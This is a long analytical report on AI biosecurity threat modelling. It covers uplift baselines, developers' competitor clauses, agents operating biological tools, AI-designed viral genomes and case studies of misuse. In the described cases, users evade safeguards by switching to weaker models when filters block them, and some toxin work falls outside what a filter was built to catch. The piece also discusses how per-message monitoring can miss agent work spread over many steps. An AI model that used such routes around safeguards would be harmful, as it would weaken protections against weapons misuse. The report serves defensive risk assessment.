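No release crosses the 8-point threshold when measured against the moving baseline, so the developer never has to strengthen its safeguards, although all five releases cross it when measured against the 2021 baseline. Together, the five releases have added 15 points, and novices now succeed more than twice as often as before.

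The Frontier Model Forum argues for measuring uplift against the resources available in a fixed year. If the baseline instead moves as general resources improve, each new model's relative effect may seem constant or even smaller, which can hide a dangerous rise in absolute capability. The Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost". It adds that such a rise may call for a response from society as a whole, and that companies and governments might not recognise this need from the relative figures.

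But it also argues that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long term, because the risk from everything else also changes. In the table, public tools alone give a success rate of 18% by the third release, which is 13 points above the 2021 level. A new model that added nothing to those tools would still cross the threshold. Its developer would have to build filters, which would turn away some legitimate researchers, while attackers could get the same help from free tools. Eventually almost every new model would cross the threshold, so it would no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest.

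A developer could compromise by moving the fixed year forward periodically, but each move would remove several years of progress from the measured uplift at once. If the developer reset its baseline to the public tools available at the third release, the fourth model's uplift would drop from 19 points to 6, putting it below the threshold even though the model had not changed.

The Forum considers the right baseline an open question. A fixed-year baseline seems the better default for a threshold because its main fault is eventually requiring too many safeguards, while a moving baseline can fail to require any.

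### How quickly open models catch up

How fast a moving baseline rises depends largely on open models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they trail the best closed models by about four months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives Epoch AI's previous estimate as six months to a year.

For the leading developer, uplift on a moving baseline is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by this lag. If progress adds 3 points every four months, as it might in the invented example, a four-month lag gives an uplift of 3 points at release, a six-month lag gives 4.5, and a one-year lag gives 9. Only the one-year lag would put the model over the 8-point threshold. So the faster open models catch up, the less likely a threshold measured against a moving baseline is to require stronger safeguards, even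 though more people then have access to dangerous help.

The estimate is not specific to biology, but a single comparison of test scores from August 2025 suggests that the gap in biology was already small. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on biological troubleshooting and practical know-how. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

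Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so its contribution to the moving baseline is permanent. The developer of a closed model can still filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. A sensible moving baseline would therefore count open models at their full ability, but closed models only for the help that gets past their safeguards.

The choice of baseline affects how to read the comparisons that companies publish. Meta reported that its Muse Spark Contemplating model scored 51.9 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test it scored 60.9, below both competitors (63.0 and 64.3). These scores suggest that Meta's model would add little for an attacker who can already use the other two freely. But both are closed models, so an attacker would first have to get past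 their developers' safeguards. Meta rated its own model "moderate or lower risk" partly because of its safeguards, so the comparison may not have decided the rating.

### Marginal risk and competitors' models

Companies often argue for a moving baseline in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what is already possible without it. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on how many people make an attempt, how much harm a successful attempt would do, and how well the safeguards work.

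As Zhang notes in the Tsinghua project, such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. One difficulty is circularity. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and either model alone would raise the success rate from 12% to 15%. If each company counts the other's model as part of the baseline, both will find that they added nothing, although the success rate has risen by 3 percentage points.

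If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to adjust the safeguards that its threshold requires, but the threshold stays the same. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim.

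There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If a competitor's unprotected model gives attackers the same help, strict filters on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and prevent very little harm. The last condition also keeps OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to the competitor's level, though it could come close. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could loosen their safeguards. The condition about overall risk has the same weakness as a moving threshold, since a series of adjustments could each seem harmless and still add up to a large increase in risk.

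In OpenAI's ordinary reviews, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions on adjusting safeguards are in a separate clause, so it is unclear whether they would apply if such a review led to weaker protection.

More recently, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The post is mainly about containing and monitoring AI models, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a competitor's release in biology.

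Appendix A of Anthropic's policy also concerns competitors but has no provision for lowering safeguards to match theirs. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. "Highly capable" refers to the automation of AI research, so a model's abilities in biology would not trigger either commitment. For any model, if a competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

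Anthropic's policy sets out its rules on marginal risk in the section on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. The rules apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

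Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. This is stricter than OpenAI's clause, under which a competitor's release could justify weaker safeguards against the same threat.

### Reporting both figures

The best argument for the moving baseline is that it shows how much a developer can prevent. In the invented example, if perfect safeguards stopped every attacker from using the new model, the attackers would turn to public tools and succeed 12% of the time instead of 15%. The safeguards could therefore lower an attacker's chance of success by at most the 3-point uplift, and it makes sense for the developer to consider this when deciding how strict to be with its users.

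But absolute capability still matters to everyone else. A health department has to plan for 15 successes in every 100 attempts, instead of the five it would have planned for in 2021. It can also reduce the harm in ways that no AI company controls, such as better disease surveillance. If a developer published only the 3-point figure, the department couldn't tell from it that the success rate had risen since 2021.

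The argument from marginal risk also takes other companies' models as given. Anthropic defines marginal risk in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" fits an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It fits a closed competitor less well, because that company could still strengthen its filters, and might be more willing to if others did the same. Developers' own releases may also help public tools improve, for instance by showing competitors what is possible, so developers may be partly responsible for the rise in the baseline.

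Companies could report both figures by publishing three success rates: with the tools of a fixed year, with today's public tools and with the new model. Readers could then calculate uplift against either baseline and also see the absolute success rates. Anthropic already does part of this. Its policy commits it to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the total. However, the policy does not require it to give numbers.

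Small uplifts over today's tools would be hard to measure. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 5% and 15%. To detect the difference between 12% and 15%, it needs about 2,000 in each group. The laboratory trial had fewer than 80 in each. A developer would therefore have to estimate small uplifts from cheaper evidence, such as tests of the models on their own, and admit that the estimate is rough.

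Publishing two figures also tempts a company to act on the more convenient one, so the company has to decide in advance what each is for. A sensible rule would use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and the moving one to help decide how strict they should be. OpenAI's current arrangement is close to this: it uses 2021 as the baseline for its threshold and considers competitors' models when it reviews safeguards. The fixed figure should count for more when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the model later and the release will raise the moving baseline for every later model.

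## Which advances in AI capability should change the threat model

If the baseline is fixed, uplift changes only when the developer's AI model changes. When the model improves, the developer must decide how the improvement affects the rest of its threat model. Most improvements leave the rest accurate, but some make part of it wrong.

| What has changed | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
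| A model scores higher on a task already in the tests | It answers more virology questions correctly | Run the tests again and compare the results with the threshold |
| A model helps at a stage that analysts thought was out of its reach | Novices with AI complete laboratory work that similar novices without it cannot | Revise the bottleneck, and then the tests and safeguards that depend on it |
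| People can work with AI in a new way | An agent operates specialised biological software by itself | Add a pathway |
| AI replaces an expert | A team without a specialist does work that used to require one | Add an actor class |

A single release can bring several of these changes at once, and they become more expensive further down the table.

### Higher scores on familiar tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 AI systems. On its open-ended questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models first reached the experts' level in 2024 and had since exceeded it by up to 60%. Their lead was largest in biology, but chemistry was catching up fast. If the 60% is a relative gain in biology, the best score was about 61%.

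A developer whose threat model already assumes expert-level answers learns little from another ten-point rise in test scores. It should test the new model and check the result against its threshold, but leave the actor and pathway in the threat model unchanged. AISI calls knowledge "far from sufficient" for matching the laboratory support that researchers with doctorates give. NTI (2026), a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that evaluations can assess a model, a set of safeguards or the effect of AI on people's performance, but that none of them directly measures biological risk.

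An average score can also hide where a model has improved. Suppose every model solves the same 80 of the 100 tasks in a test. If an older model solves five of the other 20 and a new model solves 15, the total rises only from 85 to 95, although the score on the tasks that still distinguish between models has tripled. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for this pattern with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

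Gains like these are a good reason to study whether people benefit too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models have rapidly saturated all publicly described benchmarks, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skills, and that the implications for risk remain uncertain.

A model's test scores can fall for reasons unrelated to its ability. SecureBio combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, and some newer models score lower on it than older ones from the same family because they refuse more of the questions. Developers should therefore record refusals separately from wrong answers, or they may mistake stronger safeguards for a loss of ability.

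### Help at a stage once thought out of reach

Early studies gave developers little reason to think that AI would help much even with planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. In OpenAI's test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without a language model.

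The 2026 study of novices working at computers found that AI had a large effect, so earlier results are a poor guide to current models. A threat model that still assumes AI barely helps with digital analysis needs revision. Chan and colleagues still consider physical work a substantial obstacle.

AISI's laboratory findings are more worrying. In late 2024, it first saw models produce experimental protocols that reviewers judged accurate, and later work showed that people could carry out such protocols in a laboratory. Models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a finding from AISI's internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. AISI concluded that some barriers that limit risky research to trained specialists are eroding.

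The quoted finding can be consistent with the 2025 laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on completing the whole sequence of tasks, because a novice may manage individual tasks and still fail at the sequence. The finding also lacks a success rate for novices without AI, so it does not show how much the model contributed. It justifies a careful study of the stage in question, and perhaps temporary safeguards, but not yet the conclusion that the bottleneck has gone.

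A controlled study would justify that conclusion if people with AI completed the stage much more often than people without it. Ideally, another team would replicate the result. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. A developer could then revise its assessment of one bottleneck without guessing about the others. It would also have to identify which stage is now hardest, since that stage may need different safeguards. For example, filters that block advice on production do little to stop an actor whose remaining problem is obtaining materials.

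### Agents that operate biological software

Biosecurity researchers used to divide AI risks into those from chatbots, which "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, and those from specialised biological models, which "raise the ceiling" by helping experts do more. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, April 2026) argues that agents able to write and run code could help people modify or build harmful biological tools, which undermines this division.

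The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 31 July 2026 discusses biological tools, meaning software that predicts the properties of biological molecules, designs new ones or helps plan experiments. Using an advanced tool often requires knowledge of the biology, the ability to choose the right program and write scripts, and enough experience to interpret the output. An agent is a general-purpose model with added planning, memory and the ability to use other software, so it can do much of this work.

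Testing a chatbot and a specialized biology program separately can miss what they can do together. Suppose a developer asks a chatbot to make a difficult biological prediction, and it fails because it cannot do the calculation. A second team gives a novice a program that can do the calculation, but the novice fails because the program is too hard to use. Despite these two reassuring results, an AI agent might choose the program, prepare its data, run it and explain the answer. The same novice could then succeed even though the program itself had not improved.

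Many such tools are easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

According to the Forum, agents could lower barriers to entry by choosing tools, interpreting results and coordinating long sequences of work. They could also increase the maximum harm by helping skilled people design or optimise things that would otherwise be impractical. The brief is explicitly preliminary, drawing on expert conversations and other people's studies rather than experiments of its own. It therefore gives stronger reason to test this pathway than to believe attackers can already use it.

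A threat model written for chatbots would have to be expanded to cover the whole system, including the model, its software and the tools it can reach, because the same model may do far more in one setting than in another. The Forum wants evaluations to include long tasks in which an agent uses tools by itself, and tests of whether agents can reproduce restricted tools from published information. AISI reported in October 2026 that it had tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological tools and had considered the implications for access controls. If agents can do this reliably, a company can no longer treat restricted access to a tool as a firm barrier in its threat model.

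Monitoring would also have to change. A filter that checks each question and answer may miss harmful work that an agent spreads over many small steps, none of them suspicious alone. The Forum therefore recommends separate monitoring for agents, distinct from that for chatbots, that covers the agents' use of tools, code and data. It also warns that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, and suggests extra authorisation and human review for riskier work.

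The brief also raises the possibility that agents could carry out parts of a harmful workflow with little human involvement, which fits the threat model less easily. A developer that wants to cover an AI system pursuing such work without a malicious user should probably write a separate threat model, because vetting users would not stop that system.

### What RAND found when it tested agents

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for RAND. They first asked the agents which biological tool suited a given purpose, such as designing a protein. Many scored around 80% on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic biological project and the agent had to work out which function the project needed.

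The researchers then had agents navigate two tools and perform simple operations with them. The agents showed some ability, but most could not do the tasks consistently, and success depended on the protein involved. Failures often came from mishandled data or mistakes in working without supervision.

Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help, which suggests that missing biological knowledge was often not the obstacle. If so, general progress in coding and in long tasks could make agents much better at using biological tools, and a developer that waits for higher biology scores before retesting its agents may do so too late.

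Together, the results justify adding the pathway to the threat model now, with a low estimate of how reliably an actor could complete it. They do not show that a novice with an agent could design a weapon, because the operations were toy tasks in two tools and nobody built anything from the outputs.

Other tests have produced similar results. On *ABC-Bench*, the coding-based biology test, agents beat the median expert on all three task groups. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that they did best on well-documented procedures and had more mixed results on work that required biological creativity. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of how language models use protein design tools, concludes that leading models can lower barriers by finding information, identifying tools and using them directly.

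The same change is possible in chemistry. Chan and colleagues describe two systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, in which GPT-4 planned chemical reactions and carried them out using automated equipment. GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models, though researchers supplied the equipment and materials. A chemical threat model that covers only written advice is therefore also incomplete.

Refusals make all such results harder to interpret. In the RAND study, the closed models frequently declined to answer or triggered a content filter, especially when a task involved viruses. These refusals are a good sign for the safeguards, but they don't show what a model could do for someone who stole its weights. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, warn that the way evaluators define, run, score and document such tests affects what the results imply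 about risk, and that evaluators often leave these choices implicit. Before adding or dropping a pathway because of a test, a developer should at least know which tools the agent had, how many attempts it got and how the scorers treated refusals.

### When AI does the work of an expert

An agent that operates a tool may still need a specialist to decide what to design and recognise when the output is wrong. When the agent can do that work too, the threat model's description of the actor has to change. This is the concern behind Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

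The usual division of threat actors into novices and experts may already be too coarse. Chan and colleagues expect people with university-level biology to benefit more than complete novices in some cases, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and organised groups can pool skills that a lone actor lacks. A threat model could therefore include a small team with good laboratory skills but no design specialist, which might count as neither novice nor expert under the old categories.

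Some evidence from ordinary research suggests that AI can take over parts of a specialist's job. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Chan and colleagues also describe autonomous design work by Claude that succeeded in experiments. Anthropic evidently considers protein design and other research biology capabilities risky enough to restrict, since it does not make them generally available in its most capable model.

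Higher success rates could also reduce the number of people needed. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, estimates that about half of proteins designed to attach to a target worked in 2025, up from one in a thousand in 2022. At the earlier rate, one person could not make meaningful progress in a year, but now a small team can do so cheaply. The estimate concerns one kind of design task, and a weapon would require much else, but when success rates change this much, modelers should check the team size and budget they assume for each actor.

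To test whether a model can replace a specialist, a developer could give the same harmless project to teams with a specialist and to teams with AI instead, then compare the finished work. Comparing the model with experts on exam questions cannot settle this. If the teams with AI did about as well across several projects, the developer should add a class of actors to the threat model who have the specialist's abilities without the training. If the teams with AI only worked faster, the developer could keep the existing expert class but would need to revise its estimates of time and cost.

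SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of a model and concluded that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern, partly because of their strong reasoning and partly because of uncertainty. This conclusion supports caution about a particular release, but permanently changing the threat model's actor classes needs more direct evidence.

### What AI-designed bacteriophages showed

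In the most discussed result on novel biology, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes produced working viruses. Enikos, a Greek news site that summarised a New York Times analysis in September 2026, reports that the model generated hundreds of thousands of genomes. The researcher in War on the Rocks says about 5% of the designs were viable. That percentage must refer to the designs that the team tried to grow, which would number roughly 300.

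The experiment showed that AI can design a whole viral genome that works, whereas earlier systems had mostly designed separate components. A threat model for novel weapons that treats this as impossible is out of date. The experiment did not show that AI can design a virus dangerous to people. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the working designs were at least 92% identical to a known virus. Skilled people also had to do considerable manual work to turn the designs into viruses.

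Chan and colleagues treat a working genome and a hazardous organism as separate achievements. A pathogen that could cause great harm would probably need further traits, such as the ability to spread efficiently between people. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed it by experiment. The result is therefore a reason to reconsider the design bottleneck for expert actors, but not to assume that novices can make novel weapons.

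Further revision would be justified if AI produced working viruses much less similar to known ones, if the share of successful designs rose sharply, or if the work needed far less skilled labour. Developers can watch for all three in ordinary research without asking anyone to attempt a dangerous design.

Developers also have to state how much their threat model relies on safeguards in the biological models. The Stanford team left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this kind of filtering is effective in openly available protein models but that further training may undo it. A developer could reasonably count filtering as an obstacle, but should not assume it will last once a model is public.

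### Whether to expect a sudden jump

SecureBio mainly argues that even steady progress in AI's biological capabilities could take policymakers by surprise. It warns of a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model crosses into dangerous biological capability and governments have to improvise, as they did over hacking. But it thinks dangerous capability is more likely to emerge along a spectrum than at one clear line, and its index has risen steadily across generations of models.

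Suppose a pathway to misuse has five independent stages, and an actor gets one attempt at each, with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the total becomes 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But if one stage stays at 5% while the other four rise from 50% to 80%, the total rises only from about 0.3% to 2%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether any stage will stay hard.

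Those who stress materials and laboratory skill think that at least one of them will remain a barrier as AI improves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes skill as often the main barrier for an untrained person. A researcher writing in War on the Rocks argues that any route to releasing an AI-designed virus still requires a trained technician, although tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and considers the supply of synthetic DNA the clearest place to intervene. The view that a barrier will remain would need revision if automated laboratories could reliably do the difficult physical work for an untrained customer, or if a controlled trial showed that novices with AI could do it themselves. The researcher expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s.

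Enikos reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers chatbots' net effect on today's biological risk "relatively limited". He thinks this could change as models made specifically for biology improve. There would be reason to revise his assessment if non-specialists could use those models reliably, with an ordinary AI agent doing the technical work. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that non-specialists have begun to do this, but not yet reliably.

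In the same analysis, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that a chatbot can offer a malicious user much more than a search engine can, because the user can keep asking follow-up questions. He also points out that nobody knows how many past plots failed, were stopped or proved too difficult. The small number of known deaths from biological weapons since the Second World War is therefore weak evidence about how hard the bottlenecks are to overcome.

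Unlike Endy, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models already increase the danger. Chan and colleagues review an argument that researchers overstate how much of a barrier the need for hands-on knowledge is. A trial with current models would count against both claims if it found almost no benefit at the physical stages and was large enough to rule out a moderate effect.

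The most useful evidence on SecureBio's warning would be a sharp rise in model performance on difficult biological tasks, followed by a similar rise in what people achieve with the model. A developer that saw model performance rise should provisionally strengthen its safeguards and begin a human study, since waiting for people's results to rise too could mean months of exposure. If the index kept rising over several generations while people's results barely changed, the developer could respond to further increases with new test runs and leave the bottlenecks in its threat model unchanged.

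## How geopolitical change enters the threat model

A threat model can also go out of date while AI stays the same. A government may start a weapons programme, or a war may bring an armed group money and engineers. Such events can change who is likely to misuse an AI model and what those people already have. A developer therefore needs to know which part of its threat model an event affects, or it will either ignore the event or rewrite too much.

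| Event | Part it changes | What the developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| A state starts or expands a weapons programme | Actor | Whether the threat model includes a funded team with its own experts and laboratory |
| A violent group takes an interest in such weapons | Actor | Whether it covers groups, and how many attempts it expects |
| A war breaks out | Resources | Whether some actors can now get money, equipment or trained people more easily |
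| A government tightens or drops an export or access rule | Resources and pathway | Whether materials, computing power and AI models are still as hard to get as assumed |
| Governments begin or end cooperation | Pathway and safeguards | Whether the threat model relies on controls or warnings that governments provide |

### From weapons programmes to treaties

A state programme has laboratories, trained staff and years to work. It rarely lacks the practical skills that hold back a novice, so an AI model would mostly help by saving time or supplying rare expertise. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds already included one for help to state programmes with moderate resources. As Zhang recounts in the Tsinghua project, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6. If a threat model already includes a state team, news of another country's programme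 changes the estimate of how often the threat may arise, but not the tests. A developer whose threat model includes only novices has to add an actor class.

Terrorist intent affects which groups belong in the threat model and how many attempts to expect. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released a nerve agent on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, people who work on biological risks still cite the attack because they fear AI could make something similar easier for other groups. The article also describes University of Cambridge research from July 2026 on Boko Haram, whose militants used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices. Developers can therefore no longer assume that organised militants avoid commercial chatbots, although this use is not evidence that Boko Haram wants biological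 or chemical weapons.

War mainly affects the threat model by changing the resources attackers have. Anthropic's threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell already had hardware and relevant expertise. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. The case did not involve biology, but a biological threat model that assumes every non-state actor works alone with little money would underestimate a group like this one. War can also increase the harm from an attack, because damaged hospitals can treat fewer people.

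Export and access rules affect what an actor can obtain. Anthropic found a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to look for foreign suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses, despite European trade controls. Each request looked ordinary on its own. If AI makes such searches much easier, obtaining materials becomes less of a bottleneck.

Restrictions on computing power affect some potential attackers more than others. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The change might slow a state-linked team that wants to train its own biological model, but it makes no difference to a novice using a free chatbot.

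Cooperation between governments can make misuse harder. In 2019, for example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention extended its list of controlled chemicals. Cooperation can also provide safeguards that no company controls, such as warnings about a suspected weapons programme. A developer that relies on such measures should record which ones, so that it notices when one ends.

### Five biological cases from Anthropic

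Companies often know little about the people behind a request. The September report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. In all five, people had concealed their location to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Work | Institution | What the safeguards did |
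|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research to enhance a virus | Military research institute | Blocked the request |
| Planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Credible institution, not described further | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| Grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | State-associated laboratory | Allowed it |
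| Collecting and optimising animal toxins, with medicines as the stated goal | State-supported programme | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | National research programme | Allowed most of it |

In the military case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research to change how well a virus spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated, found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists unauthorised access to AI models, and banned the accounts. The platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research, and Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

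The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical. In the third case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

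The toxin projects got through for a different reason. Anthropic designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons. These users were professionals working on new compounds, so their projects fell outside the threat model even though the filter worked as designed.

Anthropic could establish what the users asked for, which institutions they seemed to work for, and that they had hidden their location. In the last case it also saw the researcher ask Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. It could not establish the purpose of any of the work. The users are working scientists, and Anthropic writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm."

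Concealment is weak evidence of a weapons purpose when scientists work in a country where Claude is unavailable, because they have to hide their location to use it for any purpose, including cancer research. Vague progress reports are more suspicious, but a researcher might also write them to protect unpublished results. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

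The five cases are also weak evidence of how common such work is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check the cases without the names. Ortutay (2026) adds in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company planned to go public that autumn and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. Anthropic therefore had reasons to appear vigilant, though it also disclosed several failures of its own controls.

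The cases are a good reason for a threat model to include professional scientists at state-linked institutions, who have laboratories and need help with design, analysis or writing. They give little reason to raise the estimated likelihood of an attack, and Anthropic does not take them as evidence of imminent biological threats. It does conclude that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

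Google published its findings in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 8 September, two days before Anthropic published its own. According to a Turkish news report, *Google'ın ardından Anthropic'ten de yapay zekayla biyolojik silah uyarısı*, one person tried to get Google's Gemini model to produce a complete technical guide to making a biological weapon. The intent is much clearer in this case than in any of Anthropic's. But as Anthropic points out, users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, so the requests that are easiest to recognise may come from the people least able to act on them.

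### The case against planning around a lone novice

Google's case resembles the scenario that developers have studied most, in which one person with little training asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that the field concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects terrorist groups and states. Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction.

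Hersman and Nelson argue on technical grounds that a pandemic virus is a poor stand-in for other weapons. Making and using a chemical weapon involves different steps, so virology tests may reveal little about that risk, and they want separate tests. When they wrote, in February 2026, some companies published tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but gave no details on chemical or explosive attacks, which Hersman and Nelson consider more likely than a pandemic. They also warn that someone who explores using AI for a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, but they give no example of an attacker who did this.

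Anthropic's cases support their point about actors, since none of the five involves a lone novice and two concern toxins, which do not spread from person to person. But a selection of notable cases would be unlikely to include routine requests from novices, however many there were.

Developers can reasonably reply that far more people have a science degree than work in a weapons programme, so help that works for novices could add the most potential attackers. States already have experts, so they may gain less from a model's advice. Novices are also easier to study, since researchers can recruit them for a trial but cannot recruit a weapons programme. Even a study of novices has to stop well short of making a weapon. Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, in the article The Irish Times carried, that "you can't test biology end to end".

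The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the US government's AI testing centre to rank biological risks by outcome, identify the capabilities that could lead to the worst outcomes, and only then design tests. It warns against shifting attention to less consequential risks. On another page, though, the Center calls pandemic-scale harms the minimum that governance should cover.

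These replies justify testing novices first, and perhaps spending most of the budget on pandemic viruses, but they do not justify leaving out chemical weapons. Novices could attempt those too, and researchers could use harmless chemical stand-in tasks in the same kind of trial. Groups are also easier to study than the reply implies. Zhang describes threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Researchers could vary one attribute at a time, for example by comparing people who work alone with equally trained teams of four. This would show whether AI helps a team more than a single person, though it would not reproduce a terrorist group's motives or discipline.

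States remain the hardest actors to study. A developer can test whether its model speeds up experts on harmless projects, but those tests don't show which governments want the help or what their scientists already know.

### What governments know and companies don't

Intelligence agencies may have some of those answers, but they keep them classified. According to Hersman and Nelson, companies lack classified intelligence on states and other actors, while governments lack a full understanding of AI capabilities and data on suspicious users. In the military case, Anthropic could see the grant application and the institute's name. An intelligence agency might know what else the institute does, but would probably never have seen the application.

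AI companies and governments already share some information. Anthropic shared its findings on the military case with government authorities and the other affected AI companies. Google DeepMind works with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, and plans more work on threat intelligence, according to The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program*.

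Sharing more information about dangerous findings would create legal problems for companies. Hersman (2026) explains in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that export-control and nonproliferation laws restrict information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that passes on a dangerous finding could face civil or criminal penalties, so keeping quiet may be safer. Competition law can also make companies wary of pooling information.

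#### The proposed fusion centre

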